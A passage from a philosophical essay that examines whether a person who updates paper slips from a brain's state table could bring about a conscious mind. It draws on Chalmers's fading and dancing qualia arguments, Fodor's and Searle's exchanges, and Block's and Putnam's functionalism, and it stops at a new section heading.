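The philosopher David Chalmers agrees that the operator in the Chinese room understands no Chinese. But in *The Conscious Mind* (1996), he argues that a system with the same detailed pattern of cause and effect as a conscious brain has the same experiences as that brain, whatever its parts are made of. If he is right, a person who updates slips of paper from a suitable table brings about a conscious mind, but does only what gears or transistors could have done.

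Chalmers calls this the principle of organisational invariance. A description of a system's functional organisation lists its components, the states each can be in, and how each component's next state depends on the inputs and the present states of the others. It must be detailed enough to determine how the system would behave in any circumstances. For a brain, he usually assumes one component per neuron. He means the principle as a law of nature, not a truth of logic. A dropped plate could fly upwards without contradiction, but the laws of nature forbid it, and he thinks they also forbid a system organised like a waking brain from feeling nothing. Unlike the functionalists Block describes, he doesn't think that experience *is* organisation, only that the two always occur together.

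### From neurons to slips of paper

Chalmers starts with a Chinese speaker looking at a red apple. He supposes that each of her neurons has a limited number of relevant states, and that a table gives the rules for how each neuron's state depends on the states of the others. He then gradually changes what carries out the rules.

1. A tiny demon replaces one neuron. It takes in the signals that the neuron would have received, works out what the neuron would have done, and stimulates the neighbouring cells accordingly.
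2. More demons replace more neurons, until the skull contains nothing but billions of demons signalling to one another. If they won't fit, they can work outside the skull by radio.
3. Two neighbouring demons give way to one, who does both jobs. To keep track, he leaves a piece of paper at each neuron's old location and writes that neuron's state on it.
4. The mergers continue until a single demon is dashing around the skull among billions of slips, rewriting each one according to what the neighbouring slips say.

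If the demon and his slips move to a room, he becomes the operator of a Chinese room whose rule book describes a brain. Chalmers credits Haugeland with comparing Searle's operator to a demon running about in a skull, and notes that the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter had outlined a similar series of cases. Chalmers had already briefly combined the two cases in *Absent Qualia, Fading Qualia, Dancing Qualia* (1995), where he called the last remaining worker "a sort of causal facilitator".

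The phrase describes the demon's place in the chain of causes. In the brain, one neuron's firing makes another neuron fire. At the end of the series, the mark on one slip affects the demon who reads it, and through him the mark on another slip. If the first mark had been different, the second would have been too. The slips replace the neurons, and the demon replaces whatever makes one neuron's state affect another's. Chalmers concludes that the demon's consciousness is "entirely irrelevant to the functioning of the system", and that a simple look-up table could do his job.

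This look-up table only has to list each neuron's next state, given the states of the neurons that affect it. Block described a much larger table, which stores an output for every possible pattern of inputs to a whole person. Many people think a machine using Block's table wouldn't be conscious, and Chalmers's argument is compatible with that view. When a small table replaces the demon, the billions of slips remain and still affect one another, whereas Block's table has nothing corresponding to the slips.

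Chalmers extends the same series of cases to Searle's memorised program. The demon gradually memorises the rules and the contents of the slips, so the records move from the skull into his enormous memory. The records still affect one another as before, and Chalmers thinks the Chinese speaker's experience continues unchanged. The experience still isn't the demon's, because his own thoughts are organised quite differently from the records.

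Chalmers replies that even if all this concerns only programs that copy a brain neuron by neuron, one such program is enough, because Searle's argument was supposed to work against every program. If an operator with paper can bring about a mind by running one program, it becomes an open question which others would also do so.

The series so far shows only that the organisation persists through the last case. Chalmers has two arguments that experience persists too, and he states both for silicon chips before applying them to demons.

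### Fading qualia

Qualia are the qualities of experience, such as how red looks or how a headache feels. Suppose a system organised like Chalmers's brain, but with chips for neurons, has no qualia. Chalmers calls this system Robot and imagines a long row of partly replaced brains between himself and it. He also imagines being at a basketball game, with fans shouting, players in bright red and yellow, and a throbbing headache. Everyone in the row describes the game the same way, because they all have the same organisation. But Chalmers is having these experiences and Robot isn't, so they must disappear somewhere along the row.

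If experience disappeared all at once, replacing one neuron would abolish a whole field of vivid experience, and putting the neuron back would restore it. Chalmers finds this very implausible because quantities don't change in sudden jumps under the fundamental laws we know, and any particular point for the break, such as when half or a quarter of the neurons had been replaced, would be arbitrary.

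Otherwise the experiences fade. Somewhere in the middle of the row is Joe, who sees tepid pink where Chalmers sees bright red, hears the crowd as a distant rumble, and has only a twinge in his head. Joe exclaims about the vivid uniforms and complains about the noise. He is sincere, since his judgements come from the same processes as Chalmers's, working in the same way. He is a reasonable, attentive person who is wrong about almost everything he feels, and he can never find out. Chalmers thinks it very unlikely that such a person could exist. If no such person could exist, experience doesn't fade along the row, and Robot is conscious.

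The argument has three premises:

1. Each replacement leaves the functional organisation exactly as it was.
2. Rich experience can't vanish in a single small step.
3. A rational conscious being whose judgement is working properly can't be massively mistaken about its own experience.

The third has attracted the most criticism. Some patients with brain damage are blind but insist that they can see, so people can be wrong about their experience. Chalmers answers that these patients' judgement is impaired, whereas Joe reasons as well as anybody. He also denies repeating the old fallacy of removing grains from a heap one at a time and concluding that a single grain is a heap. He allows that consciousness might come in degrees, but he objects to what the intermediate degrees would be like.

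Another worry is that if consciousness survives the small steps from a brain to Robot, it might also survive small steps to anything that behaves like a person, including Block's giant table. Chalmers replies that a system can behave like him without making the same judgements, just as a perfect actor can complain about a headache without believing he has one. There also seems to be no way to turn a brain into the giant table by small steps without changing its behaviour.

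Searle had already described a patient in Joe's position in a 1992 book, but he imagined the patient's experience differently. As the chips take over, the patient realises that he is going blind. He wants to cry out that he can't see anything, but hears his own voice reporting a red object in front of him. He is right about his experience but has lost control of what he says.

Chalmers asks what in the patient's head could be responsible for his horror. The remaining neurons are doing exactly what they did in the healthy brain, when they supported thoughts about basketball, and Searle would hardly attribute the horror to the chips. It would have to come from some mysterious effect of mixing neurons and silicon that made no difference to how either worked. This is a good reply, and it means Searle must choose between Joe and the sudden break.

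### Dancing qualia

Robot might be conscious but have different experiences, perhaps blue ones where Chalmers has red. The fading argument can't rule this out, because the people in the middle of the row could see colours between red and blue that are as vivid and varied as Chalmers's. There would be nothing especially odd about these people.

Chalmers addresses this possibility with a switch. He divides the row into ten stretches and points out that ten unnoticeable differences don't add up to the difference between red and blue, so replacing some tenth of the brain must change the experience noticeably. He imagines that surgeons build a silicon copy of that tenth, install it in his head beside the original, and fit a switch that determines which of the two affects the rest of his brain. Then they flip the switch back and forth while he looks at an apple. If Robot sees blue, the apple should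 change colour before his eyes each time. But the rest of his brain receives the same signals from either circuit, so he doesn't start, exclaim or even lose his train of thought.

The premise is that a rational person who is paying attention can notice a large change in his experience. Chalmers supports it by pointing out that molecules in our brains constantly change in ways that don't affect how the brain functions. If such changes could swap red for blue without our noticing, this might be happening to all of us now. He thinks we dismiss this idea because we already accept the premise. The switch can also be used to argue against the possibility that Robot feels nothing, if it alternates between vivid and faint experiences instead of red and blue.

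The philosopher Terry Horgan suggested how someone might miss such a change. Suppose surgeons rewire the inputs to a central area of the brain so that blue things have the effects there that red things used to have. They also rewire the area's outputs so that the rest of the brain works as before. The person's experience would presumably change from red to blue, but he would behave as if nothing had happened. Chalmers points out that this would be a far larger job than installing a switch, because the outputs include memories and instructions to muscles, which don't come in simple red and blue versions. The rewired brain also has a different organisation, so it couldn't be a counterexample to his principle. It might still be a counterexample to the premise about noticing, if anyone could do the rewiring.

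Chalmers acknowledges some gaps in his argument, since people often miss large changes in the parts of a picture they aren't attending to and might also miss very small shifts in shade. A human operator's speed is a more serious difficulty. If he took ten seconds over each slip, he would need more than 300 years to go through a billion of them once. Nobody could switch such a system into a working brain, which needs its signals in milliseconds. Chalmers replies that it would be arbitrary for a change of speed to alter experience when no other change that preserved the organisation could.

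Slowness is less of a problem for the fading argument, because Joe would be just as mistaken about his experience if he were slow. When Chalmers extends the argument to the population of a country, he expands the silicon system to many square miles across, slows all of it down, and only then replaces the chips with people. The demons could slow down in the same way once no neurons were left, as long as their inputs slowed down too. In 1996 Chalmers thought the dancing argument was stronger, but Mogensen (2025), in *How to resist the Fading Qualia Argument*, reports that he now prefers the fading argument.

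### Could there be a Joe?

In *Consciousness & the Philosophers*, his review of Chalmers's book, Searle (1997) dismisses both arguments as begging the question. He asks us to imagine a robot that behaves as if it were conscious but has nothing like the brain structure that causes consciousness. It would have the functional organisation without the experience, and he thinks Chalmers's arguments don't show this to be impossible.

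This criticism would be fair if Chalmers had claimed to prove his principle, but he claims only to show how implausible the alternatives are. He compares his thought experiments to Schrödinger's cat, which every interpretation of quantum mechanics has to account for, though it doesn't decide between them. The robot is at the far end of the row of cases, whereas the difficulty for Searle is in the middle. Searle also mentions patients with Guillain-Barré syndrome who are fully conscious but so paralysed that doctors take them for dead. These patients show that consciousness can exist without the usual behaviour, but Chalmers's principle also covers the organisation inside the head, which may be nearly intact in them.

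In the letters that followed Searle's review, he and Chalmers disagreed about how much the claim that brains cause consciousness explains. Searle had argued that a substitute for the brain must have at least the brain's power to cause consciousness, just as a diesel engine needs enough power to drive a car as fast as a petrol engine does. Chalmers can accept this, but he complained that it only states the problem, because we want to know which of the brain's properties have that power. He thinks the brain's organisation does, while Searle thinks specific neurobiological structures do, though Searle says that nobody yet knows the details.

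Schwitzgebel (2010), in *Chalmers's Fading/Dancing Qualia and Self-Knowledge*, objects to the premise about noticing. He doesn't find it absurd that introspection could miss a real change in experience if the signals passing from the back of the brain to the front are exactly the same before and after the switch, since whatever does the noticing has only those signals to rely on. Mogensen reports a related objection that Block made in 2023. Chalmers says that nothing is wrong with Joe because Joe's organisation is the same as a healthy person's. But Joe's introspection is wrong about nearly everything, which sounds like a disorder, and Chalmers can't define disorders by organisation alone without assuming what he wants to prove.

 

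All our evidence that people are roughly right about their own experience comes from people whose heads contain only neurons. Joe's reports add no evidence, because he would say the same things whether or not the premise was true. Anyone who doubts Robot's claim to be conscious also needs a reason to trust Joe more, since the same organisation produces what both of them say. Chalmers can answer that a principle covering all rational conscious beings is simpler than one with an exception for brains that contain chips, which is a modest reason to prefer his view.

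Mogensen tries to avoid both a case like Joe's and the sudden break. He starts from a biological theory on which the experience of the game is a particular pattern of activity across the whole brain, and has to be *brain* activity, much as water has to be H₂O. As chips replace neurons, the pattern stays the same, but it becomes less clear that it is going on in a brain, and no exact number of chips turns a brain into something else. So for someone in the middle of the row, it is neither definitely true nor definitely false that he is having the original vivid experience, but it is definitely true that he is having no other, so nobody in the row sees tepid pink. There are also no two neighbours of whom it is true that the first has the experience and the second lacks it.

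Mogensen says this reply depends on two controversial assumptions, that consciousness has vague boundaries and that conscious activity involves the brain as a whole. If each part of an experience depended on its own patch of brain, chips might remove the colours and leave the sounds, and the result would again be someone like Joe. Mogensen also discusses the philosopher Nick Bostrom's proposal that Joe's experience is the same as Chalmers's in quality but smaller in quantity. Mogensen objects that if the quantity never reaches zero, Robot is conscious, and if it reaches zero only at the last step, experience disappears suddenly.

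It may also be that only neurons and the cells around them can have a brain's organisation. Mogensen cites Peter Godfrey-Smith and Rosa Cao for this possibility and points out that it wouldn't refute Chalmers's principle, which concerns only what a copy would experience if there were one. But a hand-run system of paper slips wouldn't be a copy if its table left out something that neurons do and that affects behaviour.

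None of these objections gives the operator's thoughts any special importance. On the biological theory that Mogensen describes, the experience ends when the neurons are gone, so it has already ended by the time the demons start to merge. A system of gears would lack the experience too.

### Four ways to update a slip

One can isolate the operator's contribution by changing only who updates the slips, while keeping the table, the slips and the inputs the same. For example, a slip might stand for a neuron with three neighbours, with the rule being to write 1 if at least two of the neighbours' slips read 1, and 0 otherwise.

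| Who or what updates the slip | What is going on inside | Neighbours read 1, 0, 1 | Neighbours read 0, 0, 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| An ignorant operator | Counting marks | 1 | 0 |
| An informed operator | Counting marks and picturing the apple | 1 | 0 |
| A bored operator | Counting marks and planning dinner | 1 | 0 |
| A device with levers | Levers moving | 1 | 0 |

Even if the neighbours actually read 1, 0, 1, the last column matters because implementation depends on what would have happened with other marks. If all four agree in every such case, they give the slips the same organisation, and nobody examining the slips afterwards could tell which of the four had done the work.

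Searle uses a similar example to make a different point, that "thermostat" doesn't name a type of physical object and that nothing becomes conscious by being one. A thermostat can be a strip of two metals, a device containing mercury, or a person who watches a thermometer and turns the furnace on and off. The example also shows how little the person's thoughts matter to the job. Plans for the evening, for instance, don't affect the room's temperature unless they make the person forget the furnace.

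Knowledge and boredom can affect the slips by changing what the operator does. Suppose the informed operator knows which marks encode a headache and would alter them out of pity. Her slips will match everyone else's if no headache comes up, but she would break the rules if one did, so for that part of the table she is no better than the cheat with the crib sheet. The bored operator may make mistakes. At one error per million updates, he would get about a thousand slips wrong in every billion. A device with worn levers could do equally badly.

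The comparison shows that the operator's thoughts aren't needed for the function, since the levers perform it without any. To show that those thoughts are also irrelevant to the encoded mind's consciousness, Chalmers also needs his principle that the same organisation always brings the same experience. Someone who rejects the principle can accept the whole table and still hold that only one of the four systems is conscious. They would have to explain how planning dinner could add or remove an experience without changing any marks, which seems hard to do. Searle could say that none of the four systems has an encoded mind.

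The comparison also doesn't rule out that the operator's own mind prevents the encoded one. Perhaps one conscious being can't be a working part of another. The fading argument can be used against this idea too. If people replace the levers of a conscious machine one by one, and their minds extinguish the encoded mind, then it must either vanish suddenly or pass through a state like Joe's. Mogensen's reply about brains doesn't help here, because this series of cases never includes neurons. A defender of the idea would have to find another vague boundary or accept that a case like Joe's is possible.

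### One worker for a billion slips

The operator is only roughly like a gear. In the Odd/Even machine made from a wheel, the wheel's position is the state. In many-slip execution, the slips hold the states, so they correspond to the wheels, and the operator corresponds to whatever makes one wheel turn another.

Gears and neurons also stay in their places and all work at once, while a single operator has to update the slips one at a time. Suppose two neurons swap states at each step, and their slips are marked 1 and 0. After one step the marks should be 0 and 1. If the operator changes the first slip to 0 and then copies it onto the second, both will be marked 0. To avoid this, he has to write the new marks in a second column and leave the old ones alone until he has finished the round. The new column gives the encoded brain's next state only at the end of the round.

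Chalmers's definition of implementation allows for this. It requires a separate physical region for each part of the state, which the slips provide, and that one overall state reliably cause the next. (A single card holding the whole state would not meet the first requirement.) It doesn't require a separate mechanism for each connection. In Chalmers's own example, an ordinary computer simulates a brain using a memory location for each neuron, and he regards the voltages in those locations as really affecting one another. A processor typically updates these locations a few at a time. If working this way disqualified the operator, it would disqualify the processor too, even though the processor has no thoughts. The operator is doing the job of a whole processor, which contains many transistors, not of a single transistor.

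He is also supposed to store nothing between updates. During an update he briefly holds some information, since the marks he reads pass through his eyes and brain before they affect what he writes. Once he has written the new mark, a colleague could take over, as with Turing's notes. If he has been relying on his memory of the old marks instead of looking at them, the colleague will make mistakes, because part of the record was in the operator's head. In the extreme case, the demon who memorises everything stores the entire state of the encoded brain, but his opinions about the work still aren't part of that state.

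Finally, unlike a gear, an operator can decide to stop in the middle of a round. But gears jam and processors lose power, and nobody concludes that they weren't doing their jobs beforehand. A billion parts with ten states each have 10 to the power of a billion possible overall states, and the right successor has to follow each of them. The operator will encounter hardly any of these, and he doesn't need to prepare for them individually, as long as he would apply the rule for each slip to whatever marks he found. A careful operator can meet that condition while remaining free to resign, unless there is something wrong with a chain of causes that runs through his decision to obey. If he spends a week wondering whether to resign and then writes the correct mark, the slips go on to the same next state as if he had written it at once.

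## Does following the rules on purpose spoil the computation?

The philosopher Jerry Fodor argued twice that running a machine's chain of causes through a person breaks a connection that a mind needs, though each argument concerned a different connection. He was one of the main architects of the theory that thinking is computation, so he had no general objection to artificial minds. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes both arguments.

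In 1980 Fodor defended the robot reply to Searle. According to this reply, a computer shut in a room can't know what "hamburger" means, but a computer in a robot's body, with cameras and limbs, could find out by dealing with hamburgers. Searle answered by adding to his Chinese room a ticker tape that prints digits from a video camera. The rule books cover these digits too, but the operator doesn't know where they come from and is no closer to knowing what the Chinese symbols mean. Fodor granted that running the brain's program isn't enough for having beliefs, and that a man sitting in the robot's head isn't the right link between its symbols and the world. But he thought it was a fallacy to conclude that no link would work.

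The man may be a good link. A telegraph clerk can pass on news of an earthquake in a language she doesn't speak, and the people who read the telegram will still form beliefs about the earthquake. Fodor could reply that these readers already know what the words mean, whereas the robot would have to get all its meanings through the man. But his objection to Searle holds either way. If the man is a bad link, another may be better, and if he is a good one, Searle hasn't described a case in which the robot fails to understand.

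In "Yin and Yang in the Chinese Room" (1991), Fodor shifted his objection to the room's internal workings. He now held that a system instantiates a computation only if each symbol is the proximate cause of its effect. In the room, a squiggle leads to a squoggle only because the man looks up a rule and decides to obey it. Fodor concluded that "Searle's setup does not instantiate the machine that the brain instantiates", so its failure to understand is no evidence about systems that do instantiate it.

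The abstract of Searle's 1980 paper says that it aims to show "how a human agent could instantiate the program" and still lack the relevant mental states. Under Fodor's new condition, the agent does not instantiate the program. This protects the computational theory from the Chinese room, but the theory then no longer gives a reason to expect a mind in a system run by hand.

Searle called Fodor's objection "perhaps the most desperate" of the criticisms he had met. He took Fodor to be claiming that the man isn't implementing the program's steps precisely because he sets out to implement them, and said Fodor "offers no argument for this extraordinary claim". Searle is right that redefining "instantiation" isn't an argument. But people often fail at what they set out to do, so the man's intention doesn't prove that he implements the program.

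### Go-betweens in ordinary machines

In a computer, the events a programmer cares about almost always cause one another through intermediate steps. To copy a number from one memory location to another, a processor typically fetches an instruction, decodes it, loads the number into its own temporary storage and then sends it on, and the signal passes through many transistors along the way. In the most common kind of memory chip, the electric charge that represents a symbol leaks away in a fraction of a second, so a circuit has to keep reading and rewriting the symbol. Brains rely on intermediate steps too. One neuron usually makes another fire by releasing a chemical that crosses a gap and opens channels in the second cell.

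Fodor's condition must exclude only some go-betweens. If it excluded all of them, neither computers nor brains would compute, yet Fodor says the brain instantiates a machine. The encyclopedia's paraphrase, "no intervening guys in a room", identifies the ones he meant but doesn't explain why they are disqualifying.

Variations on Searle's room make the line hard to draw. In one of his own, the operator opens valves according to a program, in a set of water pipes arranged like the neurons of a Chinese speaker. Water carries the effect from one place to the next, and the man only turns the taps, which a float could do instead. In another case, from the encyclopedia, surgeons replace a patient's single failed neuron with an artificial one that works by radio. When its neighbours stimulate it, a light goes on in the Chinese room, and the operator follows his program to work switches that make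 the artificial neuron pass the signal on. On a literal reading of Fodor's condition, the patient's brain no longer instantiates the machine it did before the surgery, because one link out of billions passes through somebody's decision. Fodor could make the condition a matter of degree, but he would then have to say how many such links a brain can have and still instantiate the machine.

Searle himself accepted a go-between in one case. In a comment on Searle's 1980 paper, Haugeland imagined a Chinese speaker whose neurons are coated so that they can't fire, while a demon stimulates each of them as if the others had fired. Searle replied that her neurons still had the right causal powers and that they "just need some help from the demon".

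Some examples do make Fodor's condition attractive. Suppose a woman has a severed nerve in her arm, and a surgeon can see on a brain scanner whenever she intends to raise it. Each time, he considers whether she ought to, decides to oblige her, and presses a button that lifts the arm. Many people would hesitate to say that she raised it, because someone else's decision came between her intention and the movement. But suppose the person at the button sees only a light, has instructions to press when it goes on, and has never heard of the woman. He is much more like an artificial nerve. The surgeon was a problem because the movement depended on his opinion of her intention as well as on the intention itself. A blind operator has no opinion about what the encoded mind is doing, so his ignorance, which Searle used as evidence against a second mind, makes him a better component of the computation.

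Nothing happens unless the operator wants to obey, but that wish is the same for every slip and doesn't determine which mark he writes. He would have written something else if the incoming mark had been different, but not if he had been slightly keener. In this respect his willingness is like a computer's electricity supply, which every step needs but which doesn't determine any step's result. Unless Fodor can say what else is wrong with a decision, his condition excludes the operator without a reason.

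### Obeying a rule and conforming to it

A planet conforms to the law of gravitation without knowing it. A driver who stops at a red light obeys a rule, and that rule is one of her reasons for stopping. She can misread the light, and a policeman can correct her, but a planet can't be mistaken about gravitation. The encyclopedia similarly distinguishes the man in the room, who follows his instructions, from a computer, which "follows" a program only "in some sense".

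In the late 1940s Ludwig Wittgenstein remarked that Turing's machines are humans who calculate. The remark is terse, and commentators read it in different ways. On one reading, Turing described what a person does when following rules and then applied the description to a mechanism, so we stretch the word "calculating", which describes something people do, when we apply it to gears. The operator would then clearly be a computer, while the gears would be a doubtful case, which is almost the reverse of Fodor's view.

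The history supports this reading up to a point. Restrepo (2012), in *Computers, Persons, and the Chinese Room*, quotes Turing's 1950 description of the human computer, who "is supposed to be following fixed rules", which may be in a book, and has unlimited paper. This is very close to Searle's room. Restrepo also imagines a manager telling the firm's human computers that he owes them no wages because a system of clerks, pencils and erasers really did the accounts. Nobody would accept this, and Restrepo thinks it shows that the man in the room is the computer whose understanding matters. He makes the same point with a lawyer who argues that the system of his client and the gun committed the murder.

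The manager does owe the wages, because the clerks did the work. But a clerk who works out a firm's losses hasn't lost any money, so knowing who did the calculating doesn't tell us which properties he shares with what he calculates. Restrepo would need to show that whoever does the work understands Chinese, just as whoever pulls the trigger is guilty. A defender of the encoded mind would compare understanding to the firm's losses, which don't belong to the clerk who calculates them.

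Calculating in Wittgenstein's sense may well require someone who can obey a rule and be wrong about it. Implementing a state table requires only conforming to it, on possible inputs as well as actual ones. Obeying a rule can be how someone conforms to it, as when a driver stops at a red light because the law requires it. An operator conforms to the table because he obeys it, as a gear conforms because of the shape of its teeth. His obedience would prevent implementation only if it made writing the right mark a matter of luck, and a conscientious person's obedience makes the right mark more reliable.

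Unlike a gear, the operator also has to interpret the rules. Wittgenstein pointed out that interpretation has to stop somewhere, because nobody could begin if every rule needed another rule to explain it. An operator who reads "if the card says S1, write Odd" doesn't look up "if" in a second book. He reacts to the sentence as he learned to long ago, and he is no longer obeying a rule when his brain produces that reaction.

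Interpretation can cause trouble when a rule is vague. Suppose a rule for updating slips is "write 1 if the neighbours look fairly active". Two careful operators would sometimes judge this differently and write different marks, so the operator's judgement would be part of the encoded mind's organisation. The rule "write 1 if at least two neighbours read 1" requires no such judgement. Neither rule mentions what the encoded mind is thinking about. If that mind sees a wet pavement and infers that it has rained, the operator obeys no rule about rain, only rules about marks. The inference, if there is one, conforms to those rules without obeying them.

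### Reading a table and embodying one

*Troubles with Functionalism* (Block 1978) describes a machine that sells Coke for ten cents. In its first state, a dime releases a Coke, while a nickel releases nothing but puts the machine into a second state. In that state, another nickel releases a Coke, and a dime releases a Coke and a nickel in change. Block doesn't suggest that the machine wants a dime. Its levers are built so that coins move them as its state table specifies, and the machine contains no copy of the table. A person in a kiosk could make the same trades by reading a copy pinned to the wall.

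Yee, in *Turing Machines and Semantic Symbol Processing*, argues that this difference matters a great deal to the Chinese room. He compares a pocket calculator that can only add with a general-purpose computer running a program that describes the calculator. The calculator embodies the rules for addition, and no one could take them out and leave the machine. The computer embodies only the rules for reading and carrying out other rules, so the program is one more input to it. Machines of this second sort are universal Turing machines. If P is a program, x the data and T the machine that P describes, then the universal machine U satisfies

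U(P, x) = T(x)

The operator is U. When he gets the Odd/Even table as P and the slips 1, 0, 1 as x, he writes "Odd, Odd, Even", and when he gets the Coke table and some coins, he sells drinks. He doesn't change between the two jobs, and he isn't built to count or to handle prices.

According to Yee, a computer running a program carries out two equally real computations on the same hardware, its own universal one and that of the machine the program describes. If the program describes a calculator, he says, a question about how it feels to add should be about the calculator, because the computer doesn't add but only brings about a machine that does. This explains how the operator can be ignorant of Chinese even if nothing has gone wrong in the causal chain. He is aware of the universal computation, which consists of looking things up, while any understanding of Chinese would belong to the computation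 of the machine described by the table.

Yee concludes that Searle's argument shows at most that universal machines don't understand the data they process, and that a machine that embodied its table might still have a mind. This conclusion is hard to reconcile with the rest of his account. If the second computation takes place in the room, then anyone who thinks a dedicated machine would understand Chinese by carrying it out should expect understanding in the room too, or explain why it matters that the table has to be read. Yee comes close to admitting this in a note, where he says that the two computations establish half of the systems reply. The other half, that the second computation understands, would depend on whether passing a conversational test is enough, or on whether the machine the table describes does what the brains of Chinese speakers do.

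People and machines can each read a table or embody one, so this difference also doesn't separate them. The computer scientist John McCarthy, in his *Letter to Scientific American about Searle article* (1990), pointed out that the man who has memorised the rules would be "doing what computers do all the time", running an interpreter, which is a program that reads another program and carries it out. Block imagines a head full of little men, each responsible for a single square of a table. One of them only has to wait until the card on the wall reads G and light 17 comes on, then press button 191 and change the card to M. He doesn't need to consult anything. Together the men embody the table, as the levers do in the Coke machine, though each man acts on purpose.

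The same operator could gradually change methods, looking up every rule in his first year and, after ten years, moving his hand as soon as he sees the marks. If a table could produce a mind only once the operator had absorbed it, the encoded mind would have to appear at some point during this training, even though the marks on the slips were the same throughout. It is hard to see why a change in the operator's habits should create a mind.

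### Can a person run any program?

Searle assumes that he can run any program the computational theorist proposes: "A computer, me for example, could run the steps in the program" (Searle 2002). He bases this on the Church-Turing thesis, which says that a Turing machine can compute anything a person could calculate by following rules mechanically. Sprevak (2007), in *Chinese Rooms and Program Portability*, argues that the thesis doesn't support this assumption and that the assumption is false.

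The thesis is about which results a machine can reach. Suppose one program adds the numbers from 1 to 100 one at a time, and another multiplies 100 by 101 and halves the answer. Both give 5,050. A universal machine can produce 5,050, but this doesn't guarantee that it can run both programs, if running a program means going through its particular steps. A single clerk can't take the steps of a program written for a billion processors working at once, though he can take other steps that lead to the same marks.

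Filipovic (2017), in *Chinese room and program identity*, calls this an atypical criticism, because Sprevak agrees with Searle that nothing in the room understands Chinese. Sprevak concludes only that one can accept this and still hold that understanding consists in running a program, since the room may be unable to run that program. Like Fodor in 1991, he defends the theory by conceding that there is no mind in the room, but he doesn't need Fodor's objection to the operator's decisions.

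How much this matters depends on how finely one distinguishes programs. By a very strict standard, a laptop that runs old games through an emulator, which imitates a different make of computer, isn't running the games. Most people would say it is, and by that looser standard the operator who works through his slips one at a time runs the brain's table too. Someone who thinks that minds depend on the order of the smallest steps can insist on the strict standard, but needs a reason for thinking so. Either standard gives the same verdict on a device with levers that read the same book and updated one slip at a time, so if the room runs the wrong program, the cause is how the work is organised and not anyone's reasons for doing it.

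### Bored, careless and unwilling operators

Block requires that a system would obey its table whatever state it was in and whatever input it received. No physical thing meets this standard without some allowance for accidents. He raises the problem for an imaginary system in which a billion people in China use two-way radios to run a human mind for an hour and control an artificial body. A flood of the Yangtze or radio interference could ruin the simulation, though neither would disrupt an ordinary brain in this way. Block answers that a bomb in a computer can also stop it from realising its table, but a computer without a bomb still realises it. The Chinese system does too, as long as nothing catastrophic interferes.

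Block says that whoever specifies the system also specifies what counts as an input to it, and in his example only nerve signals in the artificial body count. An objector might reply that an input has still caused the breakdown, since the flood affects the people through their senses. But by Block's rule, what the residents of a flooded province see and hear is no more an input than a strip of tape that a saboteur has jammed into a computer.

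The same applies to an operator who might refuse to go on. If he would quit over news about his pay, he still implements the table until he hears it, because that news is not an input in the table. But if he thinks the number 4 is unlucky and would throw away any slip that bore it, he has never implemented that part of the table, just like the informed operator who would alter the marks for a headache. The freedom to refuse doesn't stop him from implementing the table as long as the trigger for refusing is unrelated to the marks. Blind operators are fairly unlikely to refuse because of a mark, since they can't object to what it means, but they can still dislike how it looks.

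Boredom could spoil the computation without causing any mistake that shows on paper. Block mentions that his little men might think about how best to do their job and make changes "to give them more leisure time". An operator who notices that one region of slips has shown the same pattern for a month could save himself trouble by copying the old column. Every mark will be right as long as the pattern continues. But like the cheat with the crib sheet, he would have copied the same marks even if a neighbouring slip had changed, so those slips no longer depend on their neighbours.

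Ordinary carelessness has the opposite character, since it leaves wrong marks but doesn't usually remove the dependence. Let ε be the chance of a mistake in one update and N the number of updates, and suppose that mistakes are independent. Then

chance of a faultless run = (1 − ε)^N ≈ e^(−εN)

To have an even chance of completing a single round of a billion slips without error, a clerk could make no more than about one mistake per 1.4 billion updates on average. No clerk could be that accurate; even Turing departed from his own rules during one game of chess.

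But it would be strange to demand a faultless run, since nobody thinks that a person's mind stops when one neuron misfires. Under the rule that a slip reads 1 if at least two of its three neighbours do, one wrong neighbour makes no difference unless the other two disagree, so many mistakes would disappear in the next round. The table can also be probabilistic. Block quotes the philosopher Hilary Putnam, who introduced the machine version of functionalism, as describing a table's states by "the set of transition probabilities". If the table says that a slip should read 1 with a probability of 99 per cent, an operator who always writes 1 is following it wrongly and ought to be throwing dice. An operator who tries to write 1 every time but makes a random mistake once in a hundred times gets the frequencies right by accident.

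There is no general figure for how reliable an operator must be, because it depends on how much random error the encoded organisation can absorb. For a human mind, nobody knows how much that is. A consistent error, even a small one, means the operator is implementing a different table. For example, an operator who misunderstood the rule and wrote 1 whenever *at least one* neighbour read 1 would be perfectly reliable, but activity would spread from slip to slip until it looked more like a seizure than a thought.

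Interruptions do little harm to the computation. Block holds that a system can realise a table even if it exists only for an instant, provided that the right conditionals are true of it during that instant. He doesn't think slowness matters either. He suggests that we might meet intelligent beings who seemed almost motionless to us, and discover from time-lapse films that they were holding conversations. If an operator stops for lunch and the incoming slips wait for him, only the pace changes. If signals from outside go unrecorded while he is away, the next slips may show a clock that has jumped forward an hour, and the encoded mind, if there is one, would be like a patient waking from an anaesthetic.

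## Can one conscious mind be a working part of another?

An operator who implements a table correctly might still prevent a mind from arising simply by being conscious. Levers could then produce a mind even though a person making exactly the same marks would not. Putnam's *The Nature of Mental States* (1967), an early statement of functionalism, includes a rule of this kind.

He proposed that being in pain is a functional state of a whole organism. A "Description", in his sense, is a true statement that a system has certain states, which relate to one another and to its sensory inputs and motor outputs with the probabilities given in some state table. His hypothesis has four clauses:

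1. Every organism that can feel pain is a probabilistic automaton, a machine whose table gives the chances of each next state and output.
2. Every such organism has at least one Description of a certain kind.
3. No such organism divides into parts that separately have Descriptions of that kind.
4. For each Description of that kind, certain sensory inputs are the painful ones. An organism with that Description feels pain whenever it receives one of these, and at no other time.

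Putnam admits that the first clause is empty, since everything is a probabilistic automaton under some description. He doesn't say exactly what kind of Description he means, but he expects it to include preferences, an ability to learn from experience, and sensors that normally signal damage. All this fits the idea that a mental state is defined by what it does. The third clause fits less well, because it makes an organism's pain depend on what its parts are like separately. The only reason Putnam gives for it is that it excludes "swarms of bees as single pain feelers".

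Schwitzgebel (2014), in *If Materialism Is True, the United States Is Probably Conscious*, calls Putnam's clause an unjustified exception to an otherwise clean theory. Putnam doesn't explain why it would be absurd for a swarm of bees to feel pain, or why no swarm could ever evolve to do so. Schwitzgebel paraphrases the clause as ruling out parts that can feel pain, whereas Putnam wrote about parts with the right organisation. This difference doesn't matter for an operator, who can feel pain and has the right organisation.

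### Machines staffed by people

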